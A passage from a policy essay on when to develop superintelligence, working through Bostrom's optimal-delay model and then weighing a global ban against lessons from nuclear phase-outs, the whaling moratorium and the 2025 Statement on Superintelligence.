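Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 500 years of the benefits, that the risk is 10 percent now, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year gives up one year of benefits but lowers the risk from 10 to 9 percent, which is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 years of benefits, so waiting is better. It remains better until the risk falls below 2 percent, which takes about 16 years. If a catastrophe were only as bad as losing 50 years of benefits, the first year of waiting would be worth just half a year of benefits, and building at once would be better.

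Under this rule, a high risk justifies a delay only if the delay would reduce the risk. If research has stalled, the choice is between building now and never building. Applying the rule only one year ahead can mislead, because a breakthrough may first require a slow year of research.

Bostrom works out a more detailed version that counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building immediately then lengthens the average life if

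*(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40*

and this holds for any risk below 97 percent. But waiting may be better still, so he also derives the best delay:

*best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

In this formula, p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterward. A result of zero or less means building at once. The formula gives these delays:

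| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | 20 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research is slow, the best choice in the model is to build immediately, even with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. People with 40 years left to live would gain so much from success that they should take the gamble rather than wait years for slightly better odds.

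The model favors too short a delay because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Because most people alive today are fairly young, far fewer would die during a short delay than in the model. With the actual death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a delay of about ten years instead of eight months.

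Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If those lives count, the loss is so large that even a tiny yearly fall in risk can justify waiting. Bostrom made this argument himself in 2003. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the best date overall depends on important factors the paper does not cover.

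In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used an earlier model to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept even more. If so, the people who control AI companies have a personal reason to build sooner than is best for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's general direction and calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

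Bostrom recommends quickly developing a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because developers can then test it directly. An AI taboo would prevent this by forbidding developers from building the system. But his plan depends on developers being able to contain the system and on their competitors letting them wait, and he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

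### Three objections to a long ban

Bostrom said in his 2023 interview that a long ban might never end. In his 2026 paper, he adds that even a short moratorium could become permanent, and that this is more likely if it comes from a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. Each generation of leaders might also prefer to leave the risk to the next. The nuclear phase-outs partly support this fear. Belgium took 22 years to repeal its law, and Italy has had no working reactor since 1990. But both countries could watch France run reactors next door, whereas under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no country could show that the fears were exaggerated.

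Secret development would create the opposite problem, because the ban would fail to prevent the danger. Bostrom expects that some signatories might cheat, or that the work might move to the least cooperative countries. Either can reverse the result of the timing rule. In the first illustration, a year of waiting lowered the risk from 10 to 9 percent. Suppose that each year of the ban also carries a 2 percent chance that a secret program succeeds, and that half of these successes would end in catastrophe. That adds one percentage point of risk and cancels the gain.

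Inspectors could probably find the largest projects, since a one-gigawatt AI campus is hard to hide. Their task would get harder as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Strict enforcement would also be risky, because an authority powerful enough to search every data center in the world could abuse that power.

Finally, nobody knows the numbers the rule requires. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in a 2025 book, regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain. Others think the risk is small. The yearly fall in risk is even harder to estimate, although the rule depends on it most. Researchers still disagree about Chernobyl's death toll 40 years after the accident, and they have much less evidence about superintelligence.

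This uncertainty favors waiting. A government that builds superintelligence too early may be unable to correct the mistake, while one that waits too long can still build it later, provided that the ban has not become permanent and nobody else has built it first. The strongest case is therefore for a ban that is hard to break but can realistically be lifted.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is an attempt to make a prohibition both lasting and correctable. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift until there is both a broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The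 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

Germany's phase-out law, by contrast, gave its reactors closing dates but set no safety standard that would allow nuclear power to return. Supporters of reactors therefore had to oppose the whole law. If it had included such a standard, they could have accepted the law and argued that reactors now met the standard. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, that would have been a dispute about applying the norm, which damages a norm less than a dispute about whether it is right.

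The history of nuclear power suggests that it is useful to require both scientific agreement and public support before ending the ban. The 1979 study *Rating the Risks* found that experts considered nuclear power much less dangerous than lay people did. If scientific agreement had been the only condition, specialists could have imposed a risk that the public rejected. Public support grew in 2022 because of an energy shortage, so if it had been the only condition, the public could have settled a question about safety on the basis of high gas prices. Requiring both makes it harder for either experts or a frightened public to end the ban alone.

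The Statement is a single sentence that does not define a broad consensus or specify which scientists count, how to measure public support, or in which countries. Gallup and Bisconti asked almost the same question about nuclear power and found levels of support 16 points apart, so the choice of pollster could decide whether the condition of public support was met.

### Scope, review dates and judges

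A narrow ban on superintelligence is easier to defend during a crisis, because people can still use other AI for medicine, science and business. It also does less harm if it proves mistaken. The European Union's new rules for gene-edited crops show that governments can ease restrictions on one category while keeping them on another. With AI, it is difficult to keep the boundary in the right place as methods improve. An agency could update the technical limits while the general rule stayed the same, and countries could also use it to settle disputes about particular systems.

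A review date can fail to prevent a permanent ban, as the whaling moratorium shows. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits (*Amendments to the Schedule*). The commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that members had disagreed about both the scientific evidence and whether whaling was acceptable at all.

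Better science could resolve only the first disagreement. The commission's scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, and the commission accepted it. But according to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999*, members insisted on finishing other work, including a system of inspectors and observers, before considering any limit above zero. Opponents of whaling blocked or delayed proposals to reopen hunting of species that were no longer endangered, such as some minke whales. Changing the rules takes a three-quarters majority, which neither side has. In 2018 a majority declared that the commission's purpose was to protect whales permanently. Japan then announced it would leave and resume commercial whaling in its own waters.

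The whaling commission set a date to review its ban but has kept the ban for about 40 years. Belgium's parliament needed only an ordinary majority to repeal its nuclear phase-out, and it did so. The number of votes needed to lift a ban may therefore matter more than a promise to review it.

An AI ban could also acquire new purposes. The Future of Life Institute's announcement lists job losses, threats to civil liberties and the loss of human dignity alongside extinction. Even if people proved they could control a superintelligence, some supporters might want to keep the ban for some of the other reasons, as opponents of whaling did when whale numbers recovered. They would be entitled to argue for that, but such a ban would have a different purpose from one meant to last until superintelligence is safe.

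A stricter alternative is a ban that expires unless governments renew it. Such a ban could not last through neglect, but a single deadlocked vote could end it while the danger was still high. Ending a ban too early could be irreversible, so a safer design would require governments to vote on fixed dates and keep the ban in force until enough of them chose to change it. The required majority should be large enough that a brief panic would not change the ban, but not so large that a few countries could block a change forever.

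Someone also has to judge whether superintelligence is safe. Developers know their systems best, but they profit from a favorable answer. The operator of Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant manipulated earthquake data, which shows the risk of relying on developers' own assessments. Inspectors would need to test the actual AI system themselves and hear from employees who could report problems without losing their jobs.

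Even honest tests may not settle whether a system is safe. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time. If the risk stayed the same from one test to the next, it would pass three in a row about 51 percent of the time. A system with half the risk would do so about 73 percent of the time, so three passes would hardly distinguish the two. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they cannot show that a system is safe enough for everyone to live with. Inspectors would also have to understand why the system behaves as it does, and a government would have to be willing to keep the ban if they could not.
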